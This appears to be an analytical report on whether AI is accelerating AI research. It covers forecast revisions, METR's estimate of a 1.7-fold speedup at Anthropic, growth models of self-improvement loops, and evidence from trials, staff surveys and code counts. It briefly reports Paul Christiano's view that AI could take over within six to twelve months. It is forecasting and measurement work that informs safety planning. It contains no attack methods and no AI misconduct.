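Most of these expectations had no dates or probabilities attached, so nobody can score them the way the *AI 2027* team scored its predictions. One that has held up fairly well is that companies would keep AI that can do AI research for internal use. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view on deployment, half expected this and only four expected a public release. The figure in the study's abstract is higher, with 17 of 25 expecting companies to increasingly reserve such systems for themselves. Anthropic has since kept models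 such as Model 2 internal.

The sample was not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and recruited ten of the eventual participants through personal contacts and recommendations. They also used Anthropic's model Claude to sort participants' positions for some of the counts, and one author devised the categories for the main analysis alone.

### The revisions of November 2026

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecast dates several times. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. A major reason was that the team now expected AI to speed up research less before then. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August 2026, Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because three ways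 of extrapolating to this milestone gave nearly the same answer.

On 5 November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that the project's forecasters all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. They define this as the point when a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027.

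METR's figures implied that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November 2026, and in December the team had revised a similar quantity downwards. The team estimated that the speedup was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In the August grading, reality had lagged behind the scenario overall, and AI's speedup of research had lagged much further than most other measures. METR's report therefore reversed the August result for the measure that matters most for a feedback loop.

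The team tried several new extrapolations. One extended the recent rise in AI's research taste (its skill at choosing what to work on) and gave July or September 2027. Another extended staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work and gave mid-2028. The runs of the team's old model that matched METR's estimate had a median of February 2027. The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they rely heavily on recent data from one company and because Kokotajlo had already become more confident in August when three methods agreed.

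According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either. Greenblatt had also privately estimated that AI multiplied the labour of AI researchers by 1.7. The later estimate for overall progress was also 1.7, but it measures something different.

A calculation by METR's Ajeya Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, shows that Greenblatt's two estimates are consistent with each other. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so research speeds up by the square root of the increase in labour. If labour increased by a factor of 1.7, research would be about 1.3 times as fast. Research supplies only part of the growth in capability, and larger training runs supply the rest,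 so Cotra's other figures imply that overall progress would be 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

Conversely, doubling overall progress would take a four- to ninefold increase in labour. Cotra raises this to perhaps tenfold, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. If METR's central estimate is right, Greenblatt greatly underestimated how much AI was already helping. But METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3, which would make the top of Greenblatt's range about right.

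In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt gave about a 6% chance to Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027. That caution may still prove justified, because a forecaster can underestimate the current speed of AI progress and still be right that this milestone is further away.

Paul Christiano, who is now on OpenAI's board but was speaking personally, sees a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows a government, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Mowshowitz reports that Christiano also thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months and that he wants developers to pause.

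If AI took over within a year, there would be no time for the four-year doubling of world output that Christiano predicted in 2018. But Christiano had always allowed for a fast takeoff, and the November data don't contradict the broader prediction that AI would be moderately useful for AI research before it was extremely good at it.

Other observers thought some people were overreacting. Mother Jones points out that even in the small, close-knit AI safety community, most people think the most extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months. Anthropic withheld the evidence that METR found most informative, so most people who revised their forecasts had not seen it. Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50% and argued that many of the revisions were overdue. Anthropic had already estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times when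 it released Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report.

The pilot study's question about a threefold acceleration remains open. METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, but the pilot study's baseline ended at the start of 2024. METR also publicly relied on an index of test scores rather than effective compute.

### How errors in level and shape change the date

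Missing a date doesn't always mean missing a sudden gain, because a perfectly steady trend can reach a milestone early if forecasters misjudged where it stood. The simplest of Kokotajlo's August models shows how much each mistake matters. It assumes that the part of coding uplift above 1 grows exponentially, and that AI will be able to replace a company's programmers when uplift reaches 20:

months remaining = T × log₂((20 − 1) / (U − 1))

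U is the present uplift and T is the number of months U − 1 takes to double. Kokotajlo's medians were 2 for U and 5 for T. Anthropic's staff surveys suggested an uplift of 4 and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, though Kokotajlo suspected that employees overestimate how much AI helps them. The last row below adds a curve, not part of Kokotajlo's simple model, in which each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before.

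| Assumption | Months until uplift reaches 20 |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 |
| Uplift is already 4 | 13 |
| Doublings take 3.6 months | 15 |
| First doubling takes 5 months, and each later one 20% less | 15 |

The error in level, from 2 to 4, changes the date most. A company would have eight months less to prepare, but growth would be no faster than expected. Sudden gains also change the level, and the MATH result shows that a single release can immediately cause such an error.

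The last two rows give the same date, so a forecaster who assumed a steady 3.6-month doubling would look right at the milestone even if doublings were getting shorter. Ten months later, the steady curve would reach an uplift of about 130, while the accelerating curve would already have risen to infinity. Something would interrupt real growth before that point, but nobody could have detected the difference from the forecaster's good record up to the milestone.

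## How a self-improvement loop would look in its first years

In a self-improvement loop, doubling times get shorter only if AI systems get better at research faster than the research gets harder. Economists first used a growth model of these two effects to study technological progress in general, and AI researchers now apply it to AI software.

Let A be the level of a company's software, measured by its efficiency, so that A doubles when the same result takes half as much computing. The growth rate of A is

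g = θ × L^λ × A^(−β)

L is the amount of research labour and θ is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast; if it is below 1, they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β sets how quickly good ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, growth slows by 29% each time A doubles.

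While people do the research, a company can keep software efficiency growing at a steady rate g by hiring. If its research staff grows at a rate n, hiring exactly offsets the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas when λ × n = β × g. The ratio g/n then equals λ/β, which economists call the returns to research effort, or r. When r is 1, software efficiency doubles in the time it takes the research staff to double.

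Once the company has fully automated its research, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips, so labour (L) grows in proportion to software efficiency (A). Substituting A for L gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β).

If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, for example, r is 1.2. When A doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.6, or 1.52, and the greater difficulty of finding ideas divides it by 2^0.5, or 1.41. The growth rate rises by 7%, and by another 7% with the next doubling. If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and growth stays exponential. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, even though AI does all the research.

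### Three loops that start out alike

Imagine a company that has just automated its research and whose software is growing at a rate of 1 per year, which means that A becomes about 2.7 times as large annually. If λ − β is 0.1 and A starts at 1, the growth rate is A^0.1, and solving the equation gives

ln A = −10 × ln(1 − t/10)

ln is the natural logarithm and t is time in years. The table compares this accelerating loop with an exponential one (λ − β = 0) and a fading one (λ − β = −0.1).

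| Years | ln A, fading | ln A, exponential | ln A, accelerating | Growth rate, accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2.23 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 2.62 | 3.00 | 3.57 | 1.43 |
| 5 | 4.05 | 5.00 | 6.93 | 2.00 |

After one year, the accelerating loop's software is only about 5% more efficient than exponential growth would have made it. After five years, it is nearly seven times as efficient as it would have been under exponential growth, and it is growing twice as fast as at the start. Its efficiency curve would go vertical in year ten.

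Now suppose the company measures its software once a year, with a typical error of 20% that varies from one measurement to the next. An analyst who doesn't know the true growth rate has to look for a bend in the line. The bend is 0.25 standard errors after two years, 0.7 after three, 1.5 after four and 2.9 after five. By the usual threshold of two, the analyst would notice the acceleration in the fifth year, when growth had almost doubled. If the measurement error were 5%, the analyst would notice it in the third year.

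Existing measurements are not that precise. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites Anson Ho and colleagues' analysis of 231 language models, which found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. The 95% interval ran from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or growth rates of 0.58 to 1.85 per year. The accelerating loop's growth rate would stay within that range for about four and a half years.

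A clear bend would not be conclusive either, because progress should also speed up while a company is handing research over to AI, whatever the value of r. If automation multiplies research labour by ten over a few years and λ is 0.5, the pace roughly triples. Whether it keeps rising after the handover depends on r. Research labour could also grow by much more than tenfold. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI's computers could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers if expert-level AI cost about as much to run as today's systems.

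### The evidence that r is above 1

Researchers can estimate r without waiting for a bend, using data from the years in which people did the work. Ho and Parker Whitfill did this in 2025 for three areas of AI research, measuring each area's labour by the number of people who had published papers in it. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate for language models was 1.89, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two areas included values below 1.

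Tadepalli lists other published estimates. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden found 1.2 for computer vision, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and Ege Erdil and colleagues found 0.83 for chess programs. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Davidson, compared progress in several fields with growth in research effort and estimated a range of 1 to 4.

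Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, worked out how fast a loop with Ho and Whitfill's numbers would run. Averaged across the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. Growth becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace of improvement in training efficiency, nine doublings take

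4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. This calculation starts at full automation and assumes nothing else slows progress.

The value of 1.40 for λ is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas Tadepalli and Ord both follow the usual practice of keeping λ at or below 1. Naam objects to this assumption in particular in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*. With r held at 1.39 and the first doubling still taking 4.5 months, lowering λ to 1 delays the tenfold pace from 17 months to 23, and lowering it to 0.5 delays it to 44. A safety team therefore can't work out how much time it has from an estimate of r alone.

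Chan and colleagues acknowledge several problems with the estimates of r. The historical figures measure how much compute it takes to train a model, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much compute it takes to run each one. Counting authors is also a crude measure of labour, since it misses people in neighbouring fields whose ideas helped.

The growth of computing power is a more serious problem. Companies were adding chips rapidly throughout the period, so some of the gains credited to better software may have come from the extra hardware or been possible only because of it. In that case, r would be lower than estimated for a loop running on a fixed supply of chips. But most estimates also leave out improvements made after pretraining and the possibility that better researchers are worth more than a larger number of ordinary ones. Both omissions would make the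 estimates of r too low.

Economists have also tested this kind of model mainly on growth of a few per cent a year, while Chan and colleagues apply it to growth dozens of times faster. They note that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, whatever its initial value.

### Plenty of researchers, too few computers

The simple growth model leaves out the computers that researchers need to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

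How much this matters depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. For two inputs that are poor substitutes, an economist might write total research effort as

R = 2 / (1/L + 1/E)

where L is research labour, E is the compute available for experiments, and both start at 1. Multiplying L by a thousand raises R only from 1 to just under 2. If labour and compute are easier to exchange, as in Cotra's square-root rule, the same increase raises R by a factor of about 32. In the first case the loop soon runs down, because research effort can never do more than double, while each new idea is harder to find than the last.

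Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out which case applies by studying how AI companies had responded to changes in the relative prices of researchers and compute. Chan and colleagues interpret the result to mean that a software-driven explosion isn't possible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms don't remove the compute shortage, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for full training runs by the same factor. If small experiments are good enough, the shortage may not stop the loop. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

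Evidence is mixed on whether experiments on small models can show what will work in large ones. Scaling laws let developers predict a large model's loss from very small models, so some experiments can use little compute. But forecasts of particular skills are much less reliable, and an improvement that helps a small model may not help a large one.

Many past improvements depended on scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Only about a 2.6-fold gain was independent of how much compute the models used. If future improvements are similar, a company that automates its research but can't get more chips may not benefit from many of its discoveries.

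Other shortages could produce a burst of progress that then stops. Cunningham and colleagues consider software with two necessary parts, only one of which AI can improve. If each part uses half the computing, cutting one part's use to almost nothing only doubles overall efficiency. During the burst, an observer would see progress speed up just as it would in a lasting loop. Some parts also have little room for improvement. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

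Training data could be another limit. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that, after 2028, the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. Companies increasingly get around this by training models on problems whose answers a computer can check. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes virtual environments in which an AI can make billions of attempts at a task.

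This works well for programming and much of AI research, but less well for biology and other fields where tests are slow or expensive. AI could therefore improve faster at the skills the loop needs without a similar acceleration elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration. General measures of capability or economic growth might show little sign of it.

### The time it takes to go round the loop

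An improvement can help with the next one only after somebody has built it into a working system. Ord calls the time for one cycle of the loop the generation time and argues that earlier growth models neglected it. In those models, better software speeds up research immediately, which is why their growth curves become vertical.

If A_n is the level of the software after n trips, each trip adds an amount that depends on the current level:

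A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

However large the gain per trip is, A stays finite after any finite number of trips. A vertical curve would need infinitely many trips in a finite time. Ord proves that this requires generation times that shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite, and gains that add up without limit. Increasing the gain per trip can't make up for generation times that stop shrinking, but if the times do shrink fast enough, the same small gain on every trip is enough.

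A shorter doubling time can hide this difference. If each new system takes three months to build but brings a larger improvement than the last, A's doubling time keeps shrinking while the generation time stays at three months. Progress may be extremely fast, but the curve never becomes vertical.

Ord's argument is a problem for the 17-month calculation, because the ninth doubling would take only about two weeks, while a large training run can take three months or more. The company would have to improve existing models without retraining them, or get several doublings from each run. If it could upgrade its AI researchers only once every three months, the same values of λ and β would give a tenfold pace after roughly 27 months instead of 17. People would have more time to respond, but progress would still accelerate.

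Some loops are much shorter, because an AI can rewrite the software around it, such as its instructions and tools, within seconds. Ord expects these loops to run out of improvements quickly unless the underlying model also changes. Loops that require new chipmaking machines can take decades.

Ord thinks progress in an explosion could plausibly accelerate as AI replaced slow human steps, then continue exponentially at a much higher rate once the time between AI generations had reached its minimum, and finally level off. An observer in the accelerating phase couldn't tell from the curve how high the new rate would be.

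Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. They are still evidence, especially if the returns to better AI are rising. Progress at a steady ten times the human pace would bring a decade of advances every year, which would be dangerous even without further acceleration.

### More AI researchers or better ones

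The simple growth model treats a more efficient AI as a larger number of researchers, so it implies that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli points out that, on this assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

To avoid this, Tadepalli divides research into many tasks, all of them necessary. Capability is the share of the tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on them per unit of compute. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks almost immediately, but the research can't be completed until people finish theirs. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. A lasting acceleration requires both to improve fast enough, so each has its own version of r.

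Tadepalli divides the estimated growth rate of efficiency, 0.92 per year, by that of research staff, 0.86, and gets 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1.

Nobody has a full list of research tasks, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon to estimate the capability figure. If the work in AI research is split between short and long tasks as it is in METR's suite, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. After removing the part of the horizon's growth that came from extra compute, Tadepalli gets capability returns of 3.45.

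The inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations from their plausible ranges. In 49% of them, both returns exceeded 1. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency didn't. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

The exercise is more useful for showing that researchers most need to know how fast efficiency grows. Learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. In the fifth of combinations with the fastest growth in efficiency, 85% produced an explosion, compared with none in the slowest fifth.

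The high capability figure is less certain than the finding about efficiency. It assumes that automation of real research increases at the same rate as AI's time horizon on METR's tidy tasks, which OpenAI's internal results give reason to doubt. Tadepalli also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, and a shortage of it could stop a loop that passes both tests. The calculation could also underestimate the loop, because it would count an AI with better research judgement than any human only as more efficient.

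### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

In the September 2026 essay comparing *AI 2027* with work inside AI companies, Naam also argued that the self-improvement loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Naam thought that even fully automated research would face diminishing returns at every step and would probably need new conceptual breakthroughs to produce runaway progress.

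Cunningham and colleagues offer a way to check a claim like this. They define the strength of the loop as the product of three numbers, and progress can keep accelerating without more people or chips if the product exceeds 1:

s = (growth in efficiency ÷ growth in research effort) × (extra research effort per capability point) × (capability points per unit of ln A)

They put the first number at about 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both been growing roughly threefold a year. They base the last on the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency is worth about 6.5 points. Each additional point must therefore increase research effort by about 15% for s to reach 1.

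Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If Anthropic employees' reports of a fourfold productivity gain were right, each point raised productivity by about 9%, and s would be a little under 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues think the reported gain is very likely too high. A 1.4-fold gain over the same 16 points would make s about 0.14, or seven times too weak, which is within Naam's range.

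Their framework also gives an estimate of s based on spending. They take the extra research effort per point to be between 0.15 and 0.3 times the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. If that share is 10%, s is between 0.10 and 0.20, and the loop is again five to ten times too weak. At a share of 50%, s would be between 0.49 and 0.98. Outsiders don't know the real share, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. An estimate of s could therefore be badly out of date within a year.

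A loop can also greatly speed up progress long before it sustains itself. If outside inputs such as chips and staff keep growing steadily and s stays constant, the formula implies that long-run progress is 1/(1 − s) times as fast as it would be without the loop.

| Loop strength, s | Pace compared with no loop |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |

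On Naam's figures, AI would have sped up progress by only about 11–25%. METR's later estimate of a speedup of about 1.7 times at Anthropic would correspond to s of roughly 0.4, if progress there had already settled at its new pace. The loop would then need to be two or three times stronger to sustain itself. Naam's conclusion that it is too weak would therefore still hold, even though 0.4 is well above Naam's range for s of 0.1 to 0.2.

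Naam has other evidence for steep diminishing returns. At OpenAI, token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold. If that relationship held, doubling the number of experiments would take about 1,200 times as many tokens. But a shortage of compute for experiments could produce the same figures even if the AI's ideas were excellent, and a count of experiments doesn't show how much anyone learned from them.

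In the follow-up essay, Naam argues that adding AI agents helps a company solve many problems sooner but helps much less with harder ones. The clearest experimental results from large teams of agents suggest that each tenfold increase in agents brings the same gain as the last, or a smaller one. Such returns are too weak for a runaway loop if every doubling of efficiency requires a fixed percentage more research. But those experiments mostly used copies of existing models, and in a self-improvement loop the individual AI researchers would also improve.

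Noah Smith, who published both essays, sets out the wider dispute in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas side with Naam, having found that each further unit of AI progress takes more resources and that ideas are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from adding four-digit numbers unreliably to solving a Millennium Prize problem within about three years. He also thinks a tireless worker could make many easy discoveries in AI research.

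Patel's comparison is a good reason to expect a burst of discoveries, but it is weaker evidence for a lasting acceleration, because the hard discoveries remain once the easy ones are made. The best answer to Naam is that the loop's strength is changing. Cunningham and colleagues agree that it was below the threshold in their data, but they think it has been rising and could cross the threshold soon.

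### What companies would have to measure

Most of the missing numbers exist only inside AI companies, or would require experiments that only those companies could run.

| Work | Main unknown | Measurement needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | r after full automation | Yearly gains in efficiency, and research spending divided among staff, experiments and running AI |
| Whitfill and Wu | Whether AI labour can replace experiments | Progress by teams that receive different amounts of labour and compute at random |
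| Ord | How short the generation time can become | Time from one model's training to its use in building the next |
| Tadepalli | Growth in efficiency | Fall in the compute needed to run frontier models at a fixed standard |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Extra research effort per capability point | Trials that compare research output with successive models |
| Naam | Value of additional agents | Difficulty of the problems that larger teams of the same model can solve |

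Randomised trials inside a company would require some teams to work with fewer people or chips than they could use. Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or twice both. If doubling the staff alone would achieve almost as much as doubling both, a shortage of compute for experiments is unlikely to hold back an automated workforce soon. The answers would still be opinions, and managers have little experience of what happens when labour grows a hundredfold without a matching increase in compute.

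Companies would also have to choose a scale that keeps its meaning as AI improves. Ord warns that METR's time horizon could in principle rise to infinity once an AI stopped making mistakes on the kinds of task METR tests. On a chart, this would look like an intelligence explosion, even if the AI still lacked the creativity or learning ability needed for further research.

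## Surveys, code counts and trials as signs of faster AI research

Companies have not yet published most of the measurements that the growth models need. Anyone who wants to know whether AI is speeding up AI research has to use rougher signs, such as how quickly programmers finish tasks, how much code a company produces, what its staff believe and how often new results appear.

A randomised trial is the most carefully controlled of these. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran one at METR with 16 programmers. Each programmer listed real bugs to fix and features to add in a project they had worked on for five years on average. The equivalent of a coin toss then decided, task by task, whether they could use AI. They completed 246 tasks, mostly using a code editor called Cursor with Anthropic's Claude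 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet when AI was allowed. The researchers calculated

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The programmers took 19% longer with AI than without it, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively.

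The programmers chose their tasks before the coin toss, so AI couldn't improve the result by producing longer code or splitting one job into several. But they were working on large projects that they knew well and that had high standards, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial at Google in which 96 engineers finished an assigned task about 21% faster with AI, though with a wide margin of error. Both results can be right, because AI may help less when a programmer already knows the code well.

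The 19% figure describes models that are long out of date. The gap between people's beliefs and the measured times remains more relevant, because many later estimates of AI's effect depend on people's beliefs.

### Why METR could not simply repeat the trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. It reported in February 2026 that AI had cut task times by 18% for the returning programmers and 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals included a 9% slowdown. METR considers the estimates unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI.

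Some developers refused to take part in the trial, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One held back tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 without it.

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI shortens six of them to nine hours and the other four to two. AI would reduce the total from 100 hours to 62, a cut of 38%. If the programmer leaves the four tasks on which AI helps most out of the trial, the trial will show a cut of only 10%.

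This bias grows as AI gets more useful, so this kind of trial is least reliable when the speedup is largest. Programmers had also begun running several AI agents at once and doing other work while they waited, which made it hard to tell how long each task took. METR thinks AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but regards the trial as very weak evidence of how much more.

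METR is considering shorter trials with better pay, and trials in which it assigns the tasks. It could also have each participant use AI for everything or for nothing, but then even more people might refuse to join.

Studying records of work people have already done with AI costs less than running a trial. METR's Amy Deng took 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven METR staff and had an AI model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each job. METR reports that the staff worked 1.5 to 13 times as fast as those estimates. Deng treats these figures as a soft upper bound on AI's benefit, since people use AI where they expect it to help and sometimes use it for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. The speedup also applies only to work done with AI, so someone who codes four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings gets only 2.5 times as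 much done.

Epoch AI applied the same idea to 41 main contributors to OpenAI's public Codex project. In the second quarter of 2026, they did work that would have taken more than 24 hours without assistance on 8% of their working days, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch also treats this as an upper bound. The increase still suggests that AI was helping more, provided the AI judge's errors hadn't changed.

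### What staff say

Surveys are even cheaper, and they can cover unreleased models. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked separately how AI affected the speed and the value of their work. The two can differ, since a researcher might build an interactive dashboard ten times as fast with AI even if the dashboard hardly matters to the project. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while the median answers to three questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

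Respondents also put their gain in value for March 2025 at about 1.3 times, although the first trial found a slowdown in that period among a different group. METR's staff, who knew about that trial, reported smaller gains than any other subgroup. Seven people reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions. METR could check the public output of two of them and is confident that both had overstated their gains.

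Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticises the company for never making clear what the fourfold figure meant or how far the company believed it. Later polls of Anthropic staff reported twelvefold uplift.

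In May 2026, METR published a review of an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It recommended asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers instead of the people doing the work.

Repeating a survey with the same people, as METR hopes to do, would also help. If respondents always reported twice the true figure, the survey would still give the right growth rate. The trend would be misleading only if they became more or less optimistic between surveys.

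### How Anthropic counts its code

A company can count code without asking anyone's opinion. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's engineers merged (added to the shared codebase) about eight times as many lines of code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI agents. This rate had been flat from 2021 to 2024. It is an average over everyone who had contributed code in the previous twelve months, so a few very productive people could account for much of the rise.

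Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code merged at Anthropic in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders had given figures of 90% or more, but these included scripts and experimental code. According to Infobae, the company reported in its October securities filing that Claude's share of code contributions was above 90% in September, and that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

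The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how fast a team works. Claude could write 90% of the code whether the team had become slightly faster or ten times as fast, and a share that is already above 90% has little room to rise. The amount of code per person is more informative, but Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If the filing counts code in the same way, output per person rose more than fivefold in a single quarter, and it is hard to believe that research sped up by as much.

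Extra code also has to pass through the rest of the organisation. Anthropic found that human review had become a bottleneck, and now has Claude check every proposed change first.

### From eight times the code to twice the research

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued in July 2026 that eight times as much code probably means more than twice as much research from each researcher. The simplest version of the argument is

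U = M^β

M is the growth in code per person, β is the share of working time researchers spent coding before AI, and U is the growth in each researcher's total output. Kwa sets β at one half and assumes that AI helps only with coding. With M = 8, U is the square root of 8, or 2.83.

This formula also assumes that researchers still spend half their time on coding. They might code less because they now have all the code they need, or more because coding has become the most productive use of their time. Kwa therefore varied what economists call the elasticity of substitution, σ, which here measures how easily extra code can make up for other work, such as thinking and planning.

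| Can code replace other work? | Coding speed per hour | Share of time spent coding | Growth in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (σ = 0.5) | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| Well (σ = 2) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

In the bottom row, people code 4.8 times as fast and spend 83% of their time on it instead of 50%, which gives eight times the code. In the top row, coding has sped up far more, but people have moved most of their time to other work. The result is nearly the same in every row.

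That stability is partly a coincidence, because σ has almost no effect when M is close to e², or about 7.4. With a 45-fold increase, research output would grow about 3.7, 6.7 or 12 times under the same three assumptions, so the argument would be much less conclusive.

Kwa also assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before and that researchers divide their time sensibly. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, programmers added about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though with a wide margin of error. Correcting for that would lower the estimate to about 2. Researchers may also write code that is barely useful, or write it because working with AI is fun.

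Kwa replies that code per person at Anthropic rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times and then 8 times over the next two quarters. AI was already writing most of the code when that rise began, so wordier code can't explain most of the increase. Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents alone multiplied each researcher's output by about 2.5.

Others at METR disagree with the modelling assumptions or the conclusion. Nate Rush, who worked on the first trial, accepts that a doubling is plausible but thinks Kwa concludes too much from one metric. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times. With that figure, Kwa's formula would give 1.6.

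Research also depends on computing power. Kwa cites a rule from Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of research grows with researcher output to the power 0.55. By this rule, a 2.83-fold gain in output makes research 1.77 times as fast, close to the factor of about 1.7 implied by METR's later estimates for Anthropic. But the match may be luck, because if the 45-fold figure for the third quarter counts code in the same way, the same steps give about 2.8, far above METR's result.

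### Work that AI leads

In September 2026, Anthropic tried a broader measure, using a scale from Epoch AI. Epoch had divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at level 3 can do large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, and at level 5 it works alone.

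Anthropic used its own models to rate the company's work from records such as Slack messages and internal documents. By these ratings, 26% of its AI research and development was at level 4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

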